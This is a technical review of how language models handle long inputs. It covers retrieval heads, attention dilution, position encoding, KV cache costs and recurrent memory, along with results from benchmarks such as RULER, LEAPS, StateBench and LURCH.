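N is the number of non-embedding parameters, D_s is the number of tokens from short-context training, and D_l is the number from long-context training. The other letters are fitted constants. With β_l at about 0.235, each doubling of long-context training shrinks the third term by about 15%. A formula fitted to the four smaller model sizes predicted log(LongPPL) for the largest with an average error below 2%. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because C is negative and it would eventually predict probabilities above 1.

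Qiao and colleagues then gave a model with 1.22 billion parameters about 99 billion tokens of long-context training, after 370 billion tokens of short-context training. They tested it on RULER, a set of synthetic tests that includes several versions of the needle test:

| RULER task at 32,000 tokens | After 4 billion long-context tokens | After 99 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Find one item among similar ones (medium difficulty) | 51.2 | 71.2 |
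| Find several values for one item | 10.2 | 28.8 |
| Answer several lookups at once | 18.8 | 45.0 |

Scores on the easiest lookups were already near 100, while scores on the hardest lookups and on tracking variables through a chain of assignments stayed near the bottom of the scale. More training of the same kind therefore helped most with tasks the model could already partly do.

Larger models may also need tens of billions of tokens or more. Liang and colleagues trained Hunyuan-A13B, a Tencent model with 80 billion parameters, on 200 billion tokens to extend its context window from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Its score on RULER's question-answering tasks, measured after brief fine-tuning, rose from 68.7 to a peak of 79.4 at 100 billion tokens. A developer who relied on the ordinary needle test alone would have stopped too early, because the model's score was close to the maximum after only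 20 billion tokens, while the probability it gave to the correct answer kept rising until about 150 billion.

Extra training can't easily make up for an unsuitable architecture. Bertsch and colleagues traced much of the variation among their 26 models to four design choices: normalising queries and keys, sharing keys and values between heads, restricting some layers to nearby tokens, and pretraining on shorter sequences. Each choice can improve efficiency or stability, and most did little harm alone, but combinations could be very damaging. After 50 billion tokens of long-context training, their worst design still scored lower than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion.

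### Training retrieval heads directly

Ma and Okazaki developed RetMask, which uses a model's retrieval heads to create training data. They masked these heads, then had the intact and masked versions of the model answer the same ordinary chat prompts. They trained the model on the paired answers with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The intact version's answer counted as the better one, so no human had to judge the answers.

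RetMask was tested on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. Llama-3.1 improved most, from 46.4 to 48.7 on HELMET at 128,000 tokens. Its score for writing answers with citations rose 70%, from 3.1 to 5.3, but was still very low. The training prompts averaged only 64 tokens and the answers 495, so the model improved on long inputs without any long training examples.

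Part of this gain came from preference training in general. When the worse answers came from a smaller model, Llama-3.1 gained 1.1 points, about half as much as with RetMask. Qwen3 gained only 0.9 points from RetMask at 128,000 tokens, slightly less than with randomly chosen heads masked. Ma and Okazaki suggest that RetMask works best when a model concentrates retrieval in a few heads, because otherwise the unmasked heads can compensate and the masked model's answers are not much worse.

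### Fewer, wider heads

A developer with a fixed number of attention parameters can divide them among many narrow heads or a few wide ones. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, compared these options in models with 0.6 and 3 billion parameters. They varied the heads only in the layers that attend to the whole input, which are one in four. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, then on 8 billion in sequences of 262,144. The table gives average RULER scores over inputs from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens:

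| Entries per head | Heads per layer, 0.6B / 3B | Score, 0.6B model | Score, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 / 32 | 31.3 | 35.9 |
| 256 | 8 / 16 | 35.5 | 36.7 |
| 512 | 4 / 8 | 41.2 | 50.9 |

The widest heads scored highest on average at every input length, with no loss on short-context tasks. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the 0.6B scores are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 8 points, and each 3B score comes from a single run.

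The benefit seems to come mainly from finding the right position rather than from copying more information. In 0.6B models with eight heads per layer, wide queries and keys with narrow values scored 37.8, while narrow queries and keys with wide values scored 31.3. Wider queries and keys give a head more dimensions for distinguishing one position from many similar ones.

### New heads or better use of existing ones?

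Most of the evidence suggests that long-context training strengthens heads that already exist. Liang and colleagues compared the 30 strongest retrieval heads at successive stages of training. After the first 20 billion tokens, 24 of the original 30 were still in the top 30, and at least 28 stayed from each later stage to the next. The number of heads above the 0.1 threshold grew, but a head whose score rises from 0.09 to 0.11 counts as new even though its behaviour has barely changed. RetMask also mainly strengthened existing heads. In Llama-3.1, the retrieval scores of the masked heads rose by 0.051 on average, and those of the others by 0.001.

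The heads may not need to change much. Tokui and colleagues repeated the long-context training of their 0.6B models with the query, key, value and output matrices frozen. The models with the widest heads still gained 7.4 points, and unfreezing the matrices added only 2.3. Much of the improvement must have come from other parts, such as the embeddings and MLPs, which may have given the heads clearer features to match. In the models with the narrowest heads, freezing the matrices eliminated the gain. The number of retrieval heads also grew most in these models when all the weights could change, from four to seven on average.

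Retrieval heads may not explain any of the gains in some models. Bertsch and colleagues found very low retrieval scores across their 26 models, and the scores differed little between models that were good at long-context tasks and those that were bad at them. They suggest that the models may have been too weak for the measurement to work, or that another mechanism was responsible. Retrieval scores also miss heads that find a passage without copying it. A more direct test would mask the heads that were already retrieving before long-context training and measure how much of the improvement disappears.

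## What limits recall as the input grows?

Even a model with strong retrieval heads recalls less reliably as its input gets longer. More tokens compete for each head's attention, and the distances between them can exceed any in training. The KV cache also grows with every token. Some models avoid this growth by using a fixed-size memory, but this limits what they can copy.

### Attention spreads thin

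Suppose a head scores one target token s points above each of n equal distractors. The softmax gives the target this weight:

weight = eˢ / (eˢ + n)

If s is 5, eˢ is about 148. The target gets a weight of 0.13 among 1,000 distractors, but only 0.0015 among 100,000. It still has the largest weight, but the output is almost entirely an average of the distractors' values. For the target to get a weight of 0.9 among a million distractors, s would have to be about 16.

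Attention scores can't keep growing to make up for more tokens sharing a head's attention. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved that a transformer with a finite vocabulary keeps its scores within fixed bounds, however long the input. If a head's highest and lowest scores never differ by more than δ, no token's weight can exceed e^δ/n, which shrinks towards zero as the number of tokens, n, grows. They measured this difference in two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, and it averaged 5.7 and 5.8 points. With a difference of 5.8, no token in a million-token input could get a weight above about 0.0003. But the largest differences were 14.8 in one model and 32.7 in the other, so a few heads could stay focused over much longer inputs.

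Real distractors don't all have the same score, and those that score close to the target cause most of the drop in its attention weight. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, showed that if m distractors score within Δ points of the target, its weight is at most 1/(1 + m·e^(−Δ)). A thousand distractors within 2 points therefore keep the weight below 0.01, even if the rest of the text is irrelevant.

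In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured dilution in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to read 256 documents and give the code number of the one that answers a question, then tested it on larger collections of up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens.

| Documents | 500 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
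| Right document's share of layer 19's attention output | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Questions for which some head in layer 19 ranked it first | 98% | 51% | 33% | 8% |
| Questions the model answered correctly | 95.8% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 0.2% |

The layer's total output shrank by only about a third, so later layers received a signal of nearly normal strength that came mostly from the wrong documents. With 5,000 documents, some head still ranked the right one first much more often than the model answered correctly, as dilution would predict. By 10,000, the heads mostly failed to rank it first. Dilution within a head can't explain that failure, because it lowers the right document's weight without changing its rank. Larger collections also contain more documents that can outscore the right one.

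Larger models have this problem too. With no training for this task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.0% with 500 documents but only 16.2% with 10,000.

### Sharpening attention

One remedy is to multiply all the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the input, such as c·log n, where c is a constant. The target's weight then becomes:

weight = n^(cs) / (n^(cs) + n)

If c times s is 1, the attention weight on the target is 0.5 however many distractors there are. If c times s is 1.2, the weight is 0.80 with 1,000 distractors and 0.94 with a million.

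Gollapudi and colleagues combined this scaling with a shortlist of 256 documents, which the model selects partway through its layers using its attention scores. The combination raised recall at 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 20%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model built from the same base. The shortlist alone reached 18.8%. Scaling can't help when a wrong document has the highest score, because it sharpens attention to that document.

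Researchers have proposed scaling factors that range from √(log n) to (log n)². In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) proved that the right factor depends on how many distractors score close to the top. A factor that is too small fails to separate the leading tokens, and one that is too large concentrates attention on very few of them.

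Another option is to replace the softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses α-entmax, a function that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. At α = 1.5, a target that scores at least 2 points above every distractor gets all the weight, however many distractors there are.

These methods apply the same rule to every token. DySCO, the method that Ye and colleagues developed, boosts only the tokens that query-focused retrieval heads pick out, and needs no training. For each new token, it works as follows:

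1. It runs the model up to the middle layers, where these heads are, and averages their attention over the input.
2. It selects the highest-ranked tokens that together hold 95% or 97.5% of this attention, up to a maximum of 8,192.
3. It runs the full model and adds log β to the selected tokens' scores in every head. This multiplies their weight relative to the other tokens by β.

On the link-following task with 16,000 tokens, DySCO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 19% to 33%. Sharpening all scores equally reached 25%, and DySCO with randomly chosen heads reached 20%, so the choice of heads mattered. At 32,000 tokens, DySCO raised the larger Qwen3-32B from 21% to 33% but left the 8B model at 2%. The extra partial run adds about 60% to the computation for each new token. For an 8,000-token answer to a 128,000-token input, total computation rises by only about 4 to 6%, because most of it goes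 to reading the input.

Writing out more reasoning may not help recall on long inputs. Bansal and colleagues had Qwen3 models look for a one-line bug in up to 10,000 lines of code. A chain of thought improved accuracy on short inputs, but the advantage almost disappeared on long ones. For a single attention layer, they proved that a new token's attention weight on the target limits the share of the target's signal it can pick up. Writing more therefore helps only if some step finds the target. This fits Oskin's finding that models could locate a distant item once they had written down its name.

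Bansal and colleagues adapt the model to each input. They compute the keys and values once, then briefly train only the query matrices to predict random stretches of that input. The method raised Qwen3-4B's average scores on parts of two long-context benchmarks by 12.6 and 14.1 points, and it scored higher than chain-of-thought reasoning that used the same amount of computation.

### Unfamiliar distances

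Rotary encoding can also make a model fail on inputs longer than its training sequences, because the slow pairs reach angles that didn't occur in training. A pair that completes a turn every 32,000 tokens never gets past a quarter turn in training sequences of 8,000 tokens, but two tokens 16,000 apart differ by half a turn. The fast pairs don't have this problem because they go through every angle many times in training.

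Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 345 million parameters on sequences of 8,000 tokens in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*. A model with ordinary attention and RoPE found a single needle every time at 8,000 tokens but never at 16,000. Dilution is an unlikely cause of such a sudden failure, because doubling the number of equal distractors can at most halve the target's attention weight.

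YaRN slows some of the rotations to fit a longer input and also sharpens attention. Applying it without retraining raised recall to 99% at 16,000 tokens and 44% at 128,000. This supports the explanation based on unfamiliar angles, although the sharper attention may also have contributed.

HoPE, a variant of RoPE, leaves the slow pairs unrotated. With ordinary attention, it reached 99% at 16,000 tokens and 75% at 32,000 but failed completely at 128,000. The model's attention was much more spread out at that length, so dilution probably contributed.

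Removing the position signal doesn't solve the problem either. A model can still infer positions because the causal mask lets later tokens see more text. Hu and colleagues trained a model without a position signal and found that between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, its average recall rose from 82% to 89% at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42% to 1% at 128,000. Over the same period, probes became better at predicting a token's absolute position from the activations. The model may have learned position patterns that work only at the training length, although this evidence is correlational.

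### Does RoPE harm retrieval heads?

Raising the RoPE base to extend a context window might stop retrieval heads from forming or make them less effective. In *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) tested both possibilities on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The three models with higher bases all had more retrieval heads than Llama-2, which had 42 with a base of 10,000. Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2, both with a base of 500,000, had 47 and 87, and Qwen2.5, with a base of 1 million, had 59. The models also differ in training data and architecture, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the base.

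To test for degradation, Bayram compared the size of the query weights in retrieval heads and other heads, as a rough measure of how much a head uses its dimensions. Retrieval heads had smaller weights than other heads in Qwen and larger ones in OLMo, with no significant difference in the Llama models. The base can't explain these differences between models, because OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 share the same base.

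Bayram tested more directly which dimensions retrieval heads need. Setting the 32 slowest-rotating of their 128 dimensions to zero cut recall of a hidden passphrase from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random dimensions left it at 98%. Zeroing the slowest dimensions of other heads in the same layers had no effect. The slow dimensions mattered in all five models tested this way. This fits the view that these dimensions carry meaning more than position, and may explain why HoPE can stop rotating them without destroying recall.

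### Lost in the middle

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models answered questions better when the relevant document was near the beginning or end of the input than when it was in the middle. Some later remedies treated this pattern as a fixed bias and adjusted attention according to position.

Ye and colleagues describe the effect as less pronounced in modern models, citing Qwen3-8B's strong results on RULER. Bayram hid passphrases at depths from 10% to 90% in texts of up to about 4,000 tokens, and an intact model recalled them perfectly.

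A model can easily find a passphrase by its content, wherever it appears in the input. The middle may still be a weak spot when a model has to use order to tell similar items apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the positional signal was least precise in the middle of long lists.

### What the KV cache costs

The memory needed to store keys and values is easy to calculate. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers in each key or value, and 2 bytes per number:

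32 × 8 × 128 × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token

For Llama-3.1-8B, a key-value cache of a million tokens takes about 131 GB, while the weights take only about 16 GB at the same precision. Users can share the weights, but each needs a separate cache.

Grouped-query attention already shrinks the cache in this example. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 query heads per layer, and each group of four shares one set of keys and values. Without sharing, the cache would take about 524 GB.

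*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes two further ways to shrink the cache, each used in different layers of the model. Compressed sparse attention merges each small group of neighbouring tokens into one entry, a weighted average with learned weights. A small component called the indexer scores every entry against the current query, and the heads attend only to the highest-scoring ones. Heavily compressed attention merges far more tokens into each entry, but the heads attend to all the entries. Both methods also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed to preserve the detail of nearby text.

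At a million tokens, the resulting cache is about 2% of the size it would be with 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. The same reduction would shrink the 131 GB in the example to about 2.6 GB.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reduces the cache further, to 890 bytes per token, or 890 MB for a million tokens. Only 4 of its 40 layers compute a long-range cache. Another 34 reuse one of those four caches, and the first two attend only to recent tokens. Three of the four caches merge tokens in pairs, so each token adds an average of 2.5 entries. An entry takes 356 bytes: 288 for its content, which the model stores at about 4 bits per number, and 68 for the key that the indexer uses to find it. Each layer also keeps a cache of the last 128 tokens, whose size doesn't depend on input length.

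Each query reads only 512 of the long-range entries, so increasing the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the computation for each new token by only about a quarter. However, some layers still score every entry to find the best ones.

### When sparse attention misses the passage

Sparse attention can also reduce dilution, because the weight is divided among fewer tokens. A target that scores 5 points above 639 equal distractors gets a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.00015 among a million. But this works only if the model selects the target, because an unselected passage gets no weight, whereas ordinary attention gives even a badly ranked passage a little.

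Hu and colleagues compared two sparse attention designs, HiLS and Native Sparse Attention, with the same position encoding. Attention stayed about equally concentrated in both as the input grew, but HiLS found a single needle 100% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 99% at 512,000, while Native Sparse Attention fell to 25% and 0% at those lengths. Beyond the training length, Native Sparse Attention ranked the block containing the needle first much less often, while HiLS's ranking barely changed.

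It is harder to tell how much compression reduces recall in large models. On LongBench-V2, a long-context benchmark, the base version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 45.2, and the base version of its predecessor, V4-Flash, scored 44.7. The newer model has a quarter of the cache per token, but it also has nearly twice as many parameters and more training data, which may hide a loss in recall.

### Memory of a fixed size

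Recurrent models avoid a growing cache by keeping a state of fixed size and updating it after each token. Linear attention is the version closest to ordinary attention. It drops the softmax, so a head can combine keys and values before it knows what the query will be. In its simplest form:

S ← S + k vᵀ (after each token)

output = qᵀ S (for each query)

Here k, v and q are the key, value and query, and S is a grid of numbers. The product k vᵀ multiplies every entry of the key by every entry of the value. The result is a grid the same size as S, so S doesn't grow as the head adds more pairs.

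If all the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, a query equal to one of them returns exactly the matching value. But if each key has 128 entries, at most 128 keys can be perpendicular to one another, so the stored pairs start to interfere beyond that number. Newer recurrent designs, such as Mamba, use each token to calculate how much of the old state to erase. This makes room for new information, but the model has to discard old information before it is clear what will be needed later.

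With 32 layers and 8 heads per layer, each with a grid of 128 by 128 numbers, the state takes 8 MiB at 2 bytes per number. The KV cache in the example needs that much memory for 64 tokens, but the state stays the same size even after a million tokens.

A counting argument shows that such a model can't copy arbitrarily long strings. A state of b bits has at most 2^b possible values, while a vocabulary of V tokens can form V^L different strings of length L. If there are more strings than states, at least two strings must leave the model in the same state. It will then write the same copy for both, so at least one will be wrong. Perfect copying therefore requires:

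L ≤ b / log₂ V

Jelassi and colleagues (2024) developed this argument in *Repeat After Me*, and also found that transformers learned to copy more efficiently in practice.

With 8 MiB of state and a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, which takes 17 bits per token, the limit is about 3.9 million tokens. A model would have to use every bit of its state perfectly to reach it, so interference between stored items is likely to cause errors on much shorter strings. A KV cache avoids the limit because it grows with the string. Even the 890 bytes that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores per token are over 400 times the 17 bits needed to identify a token.

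A fixed-size state can still work well if the question comes before the text. If someone asks for the supplier's name before giving the model a contract, the model only has to store the name. If the question comes after the contract, the model must already have stored the name along with everything else it might be asked about.

Hybrid models therefore use fixed-size memory in most layers and keep full attention in a few. With full attention in one layer out of four, the cache in the example shrinks from 131 GB to about 33 GB. The full-attention layers can still retrieve exact details from anywhere in the input, and the residual stream carries those details to every later layer.

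## How well do current models use long inputs?

The leading models of 2026 almost always find a plainly stated fact in an input of hundreds of thousands of tokens. They are much less reliable when they must combine evidence spread through the text or track a long series of changes. Long-context tests differ in which of these abilities they require, so the same model can score very differently on two tests of the same length.

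### What the tests ask for

The needle test measures only recall. The hidden sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park shares the words "San Francisco" with the question, so a model can find it by matching words.

RULER (2024) adds harder tasks. Mai and Attia's *HELM Long Context* lists 13 tasks in four groups: retrieval, tracing, aggregation and question answering. In a typical tracing task, lines such as "X1 = 12345", "X2 = X1" and "X3 = X2" appear far apart in filler text, and the model has to name every variable that equals 12345. In an aggregation task, it has to find the most common words in a long list.

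NoLiMa is a needle test in which the question and the evidence share no distinctive words. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example item in which a long book text contains the sentence "Then Stuart mentioned that he has been vegan for years." The question is which character cannot eat brandade. To find the sentence, the model has to know that brandade contains fish. Oskin's open models failed at this kind of lookup over long distances.

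Multi-round coreference resolution (MRCR) tests whether a model can tell similar passages apart by their order. The input is a long conversation in which a user requests many pieces of writing and repeats some of the requests. At the end, the user might ask for the second poem about tapirs, with the code "aYooSG8CQg" in front of it. An answer without the code scores zero, and any other answer is scored by how closely it matches the poem. Because every tapir poem fits the topic, the model has to use their order to find the right one.

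GraphWalks gives the model a long list of links between the nodes of a graph and asks, for example, which nodes are exactly two steps from node A. The model has to find all of A's links, then all the links of each node they lead to. Jain and Velingker (2026) point out in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* that following a single path isn't enough. *Trace as State* (2026) describes the task as maintaining the state of the graph over the whole list.

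The newest of these tests is *StateBench* (2026), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). It measures state tracking, the ability to keep up with things that change. For example, if John gives Mary a knife just before the murder in a mystery novel, the reader needs to remember that Mary has it. In each StateBench item, several variables start with given values and change between 8 and 64,000 times, and the model must give their final values.

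### Recall is far ahead of state tracking

The same model can handle long inputs well on one task and poorly on another. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on inputs of up to 28,000 tokens. The model always retrieved a fact from a fixed position, even at 28,000 tokens, where it also scored 90% on finding the most common words. But its score on following a variable through six assignments had dropped to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. Verma ran 30 trials at each length, so the 30% figure could be off by about 16 points either way, but the gap between tasks is much larger.

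Much larger models have the same weakness at greater lengths. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) compared recall with two other abilities in 30 models. One of its state-tracking tasks is a game in which someone hides balls under cups and swaps the cups around. Others involve tracking the buy and sell orders in a market, or working out what a code file contains after a series of edits.

At 512,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the other leading models that Yen and colleagues tested scored close to the maximum on recall. On the cups, the market and a similar game with piles of coins, they often did no better than a simple strategy such as guessing. The best open models scored above 90% on recall at 128,000 tokens, but they also scored near or below the simple strategies on the new tasks. Yen and colleagues told the models not to write code to solve the state-tracking tasks.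 A model that can run a program may do much better, at least when the changes are as orderly as they are in these tasks.

State tracking needs little memory. The positions of three balls, for example, take up the same space after ten thousand swaps as after ten. State tracking is difficult because an early mistake carries through to the end. If a model handled each change correctly 99.9% of the time, and every change affected the answer, it would get through 1,000 changes without an error only about 37% of the time.

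StateBench separates the changes that cause trouble from those that don't. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026), the accompanying paper, sorts them into four levels and reports results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna:

| Kind of change | Example | What the model needs for the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value set once | let x = 4 | The one assignment | Strong |
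| Value replaced | x = 4, later x = 2 | The latest assignment | Strong |
| Value changed relative to itself | x = x + 5 | Every change since the last fixed value | Down to chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |
| Values swapped | x and y trade values | The whole history of swaps that led to x | Down to chance at 10,000 to 64,000 tokens |

The items at all four levels have the same number of variables and the same number of changes in the same places, so length can't explain the difference. The first two levels test recall, even though they look like state tracking, because the model only has to find one line. At the other two levels, no line contains the answer.

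The Ai2 researchers also trained small models from scratch on these tasks, with up to 256 changes per item, and tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the first two levels well, and those with rotary position encoding handled about ten times the training length before declining. Transformers never fully learned swaps, even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design with a fixed-size memory, handled the first three levels perfectly at every length. It also learned swaps perfectly at the training lengths, and its best version handled about ten times as many before declining. A fixed-size memory makes copying long text harder, but it suits a task in which the model can discard each change after applying it.

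Ordinary programs contain both easy and hard cases. The researchers took short Python programs from an existing test and counted the steps at which changing a variable's value could affect the final output. Many programs had very few such steps, while many others had a large number, as swaps do.

The wording of a test item can also affect results. Small open models were nearly perfect on values that were set only once when the items looked like RULER's, but close to chance when the same items described spreadsheet cells. It is therefore risky to judge a model's state tracking from a single format.

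### When more input should help

The third ability in the LEAPS tests is pattern learning, which requires the model to infer someone's habits from many examples. In one task, the model reads many of a chess player's games and predicts that player's next move in a new position. More games provide more evidence, so a model that used its input well would improve as the input grew. Some strong models improved at moderate lengths but got worse at longer ones. Others inferred a false pattern. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was supposed to predict market movements from lists of numbers, but it inferred from two examples that the answer was always the last number in the list.

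Models that write out their reasoning often did worse than their base models, by up to one standard deviation for two of them. Yen and colleagues gave them an extra 16,000 tokens for reasoning, and some used them all listing one cup swap after another. A limit on output can make a model look far less able than it is. In an extreme case, Qwen3-8B's score on a school maths test rose from 0.08% to 93.18% when Verma changed only the maximum answer length, from 8 tokens to 1,024. But the limit doesn't seem to explain most of the LEAPS results, because scores levelled off when Yen and colleagues doubled the allowance to 32,000 tokens.

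### Scattered evidence

Games with cups and variables are artificial, and real questions vary in many ways at once. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what makes real questions hard. Their benchmark, LURCH, contains 6,550 questions about naturally occurring texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They selected these from 323,040 candidates, keeping questions from 17 existing sources, including financial reports, scientific papers and novels. They left out any question that a screening model could answer without the text.

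They describe each question by three properties besides length. Suppose the text has L tokens, of which S are evidence, and the stretch from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last is H tokens long. Then:

scope = S / L

dispersion = (H − S) / (L − S)

Scope is the share of the text that is evidence. Dispersion is the share of the remaining text that lies between the first and last pieces of evidence. A 100,000-token report with two 500-token passages of evidence has a scope of 0.01 wherever the passages are. Its dispersion is about 0.01 if the passages are at opposite ends of a 2,000-token stretch, and about 0.49 if the stretch is 50,000 tokens long.

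The third property, reasoning depth, is the largest number of steps that have to happen one after another. To say whether the film *Bichunmoo* or *Musa* came out first, a model must find both release dates and then compare them. It can look up both dates at the same time, so the lookups count as one step and the depth is two.

In a typical LURCH question, the evidence makes up only 0.66% of the text. Qin and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two open Qwen models. They then used a regression to estimate the effect of each property with the others held constant, allowing for differences between models and between sources. The table compares a question at the 25th percentile of its source with one at the 75th:

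| Property | Change in score, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Context length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Evidence scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Evidence dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |

The main finding is that longer inputs hurt performance more when the evidence is scattered. The same increase in length was associated with a drop of 2.01 points when dispersion was high and 1.13 points when it was low. Scope had a similar effect, with a drop of 1.64 points when it was high and 0.75 points when it was low. The difference for reasoning depth was small enough to be due to chance.

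The two drops differ by less than one point, although Qin and colleagues call the decline on scattered evidence sharp. The comparison covers only the middle half of the lengths in each source, so the gap could be wider between very short and very long texts. The effects of scope and dispersion also add up. Scores were 3.6 points above average on questions in the lowest third of their source for both, and 2.9 points below average on questions in the highest third for both.

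These are associations, and questions with scattered evidence may be harder for other reasons too. The measure of depth is also rough, because Qin and colleagues had Gemini 3.7 Flash map the reasoning steps for each question, and when GPT-5.6 Terra did the same, the two agreed on the depth only 65.6% of the time. Gemini 3.8 Flash was an exception to the overall pattern and scored slightly higher on questions with broader evidence. An experiment that moved the same evidence around within the same text would give a clearer answer.

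### When the search itself takes work

Jain and Velingker at NVIDIA ran roughly this experiment, but they moved the wrong answers instead of the evidence. In their benchmark, PredicateLongBench, the model searches a long list of words for consecutive words that meet a given condition. In the main task, the list holds about 26,000 random strings of letters (128,000 tokens), and the model has to find five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order.

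They then added eight near misses, runs of five with one pair in the wrong order. In one version they scattered these through the list, and in another they grouped them around the correct run. They repeated the tests with words from real documents of up to 365,000 tokens, where the correct run had between six and ten words. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with reasoning effort set to high:

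| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Random strings, near misses scattered | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random strings, near misses grouped | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Random strings, find the longest run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Real documents | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Real documents, near misses scattered | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| Real documents, near misses grouped | 93 | 68 | 56 |

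Eight near misses ruined the results on random strings when scattered through the list, but did no harm when grouped together. Jain and Velingker suggest that a group stands out from the rest of the list, so the model can go straight to it and compare the candidates. Scattered near misses made little difference on real documents, so the failure may depend on the artificial text.

The number of items a model has to search matters even when the number of tokens stays the same. When Jain and Velingker shortened the strings so that 60,000 of them fit into the same 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10%.

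That 92% is higher than the 62% in the table because they had also raised the limit on the model's output from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. Running out of tokens was the main cause of failure in the study, so the table understates what the models could do with a higher limit. But a higher limit didn't always help. When Jain and Velingker gave Opus 4.6 a limit of 64,000 tokens on five questions it had failed to finish, it either ran out again or wrote 50,000 to 60,000 tokens and then declined to answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since.

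### Is the bottleneck finding the evidence or using it?

Two papers seem to give opposite answers, but they use "retrieval" in different senses. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, argue that models do worse on long inputs even when they find everything they need. Banerjee and colleagues say in their title that the bottleneck is retrieval, not reading.

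| | Du and colleagues | Banerjee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What does the retrieving | The model, within its own input | A separate search program, before the model reads anything |
| Is the evidence in the input? | Always | Only if the search finds it |
| Measure of retrieval | The model recites the evidence word for word | The share of questions for which the search returns the needed facts |
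| What they vary | The amount of irrelevant text | Search results or complete articles |

Du and colleagues took short problems that models could already solve and inserted irrelevant essays between the facts and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts and the question perfectly for 970 out of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%.

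They then masked all the irrelevant text, so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. Accuracy still dropped by a similar amount, which diluted attention can't explain. Accuracy also dropped when they moved the facts to just before the question, and unfamiliar distances between the two can't explain that drop. Longer inputs seem to reduce accuracy in more than one way.

The larger commercial models of the time mostly held up better. With up to 30,000 blank spaces between the facts and the question, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any of four tasks and none on adding up variables. Gemini improved on school maths but lost up to 11 points on coding. Claude 3.5 lost up to 67.6 points on multiple-choice questions but no more than 6 on school maths.

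Du and colleagues tested recitation and problem-solving in separate runs, which leaves a gap in the argument for perfect retrieval. A model that can recite a passage on request may still fail to retrieve it while solving a problem. As a remedy, they had the model recite the evidence, then gave it a new, short prompt containing only that evidence and the question. This raised GPT-4o's scores on RULER by up to 4%, but the gain could come either from making the model retrieve the evidence or from removing the rest of the long input.

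Banerjee and colleagues studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages that resemble the question and gives only those to the model. Each question required two to four facts from a collection of 609 news articles. The program's ten top-ranked passages included at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%.

On 50 of these questions, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered 60%, 48% and 44% correctly from the ten passages. When the models received every article that contained a needed fact, mixed with 20 others, they scored 86%, 82% and 78%. The second condition guarantees that the evidence is present, so the comparison shows how much accuracy the models lose to a poor search. It is only weak evidence of how well they read.

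A fairer comparison used 38 questions about research papers, with the same 11 papers available to both methods. Five leading models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the full papers than with the better of two search methods. With so few questions, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Both findings can therefore be true, because a RAG system can fail when the evidence never reaches the model and also when the model has the evidence in its input. Banerjee and colleagues themselves cite Du and colleagues as a sign of a processing bottleneck.

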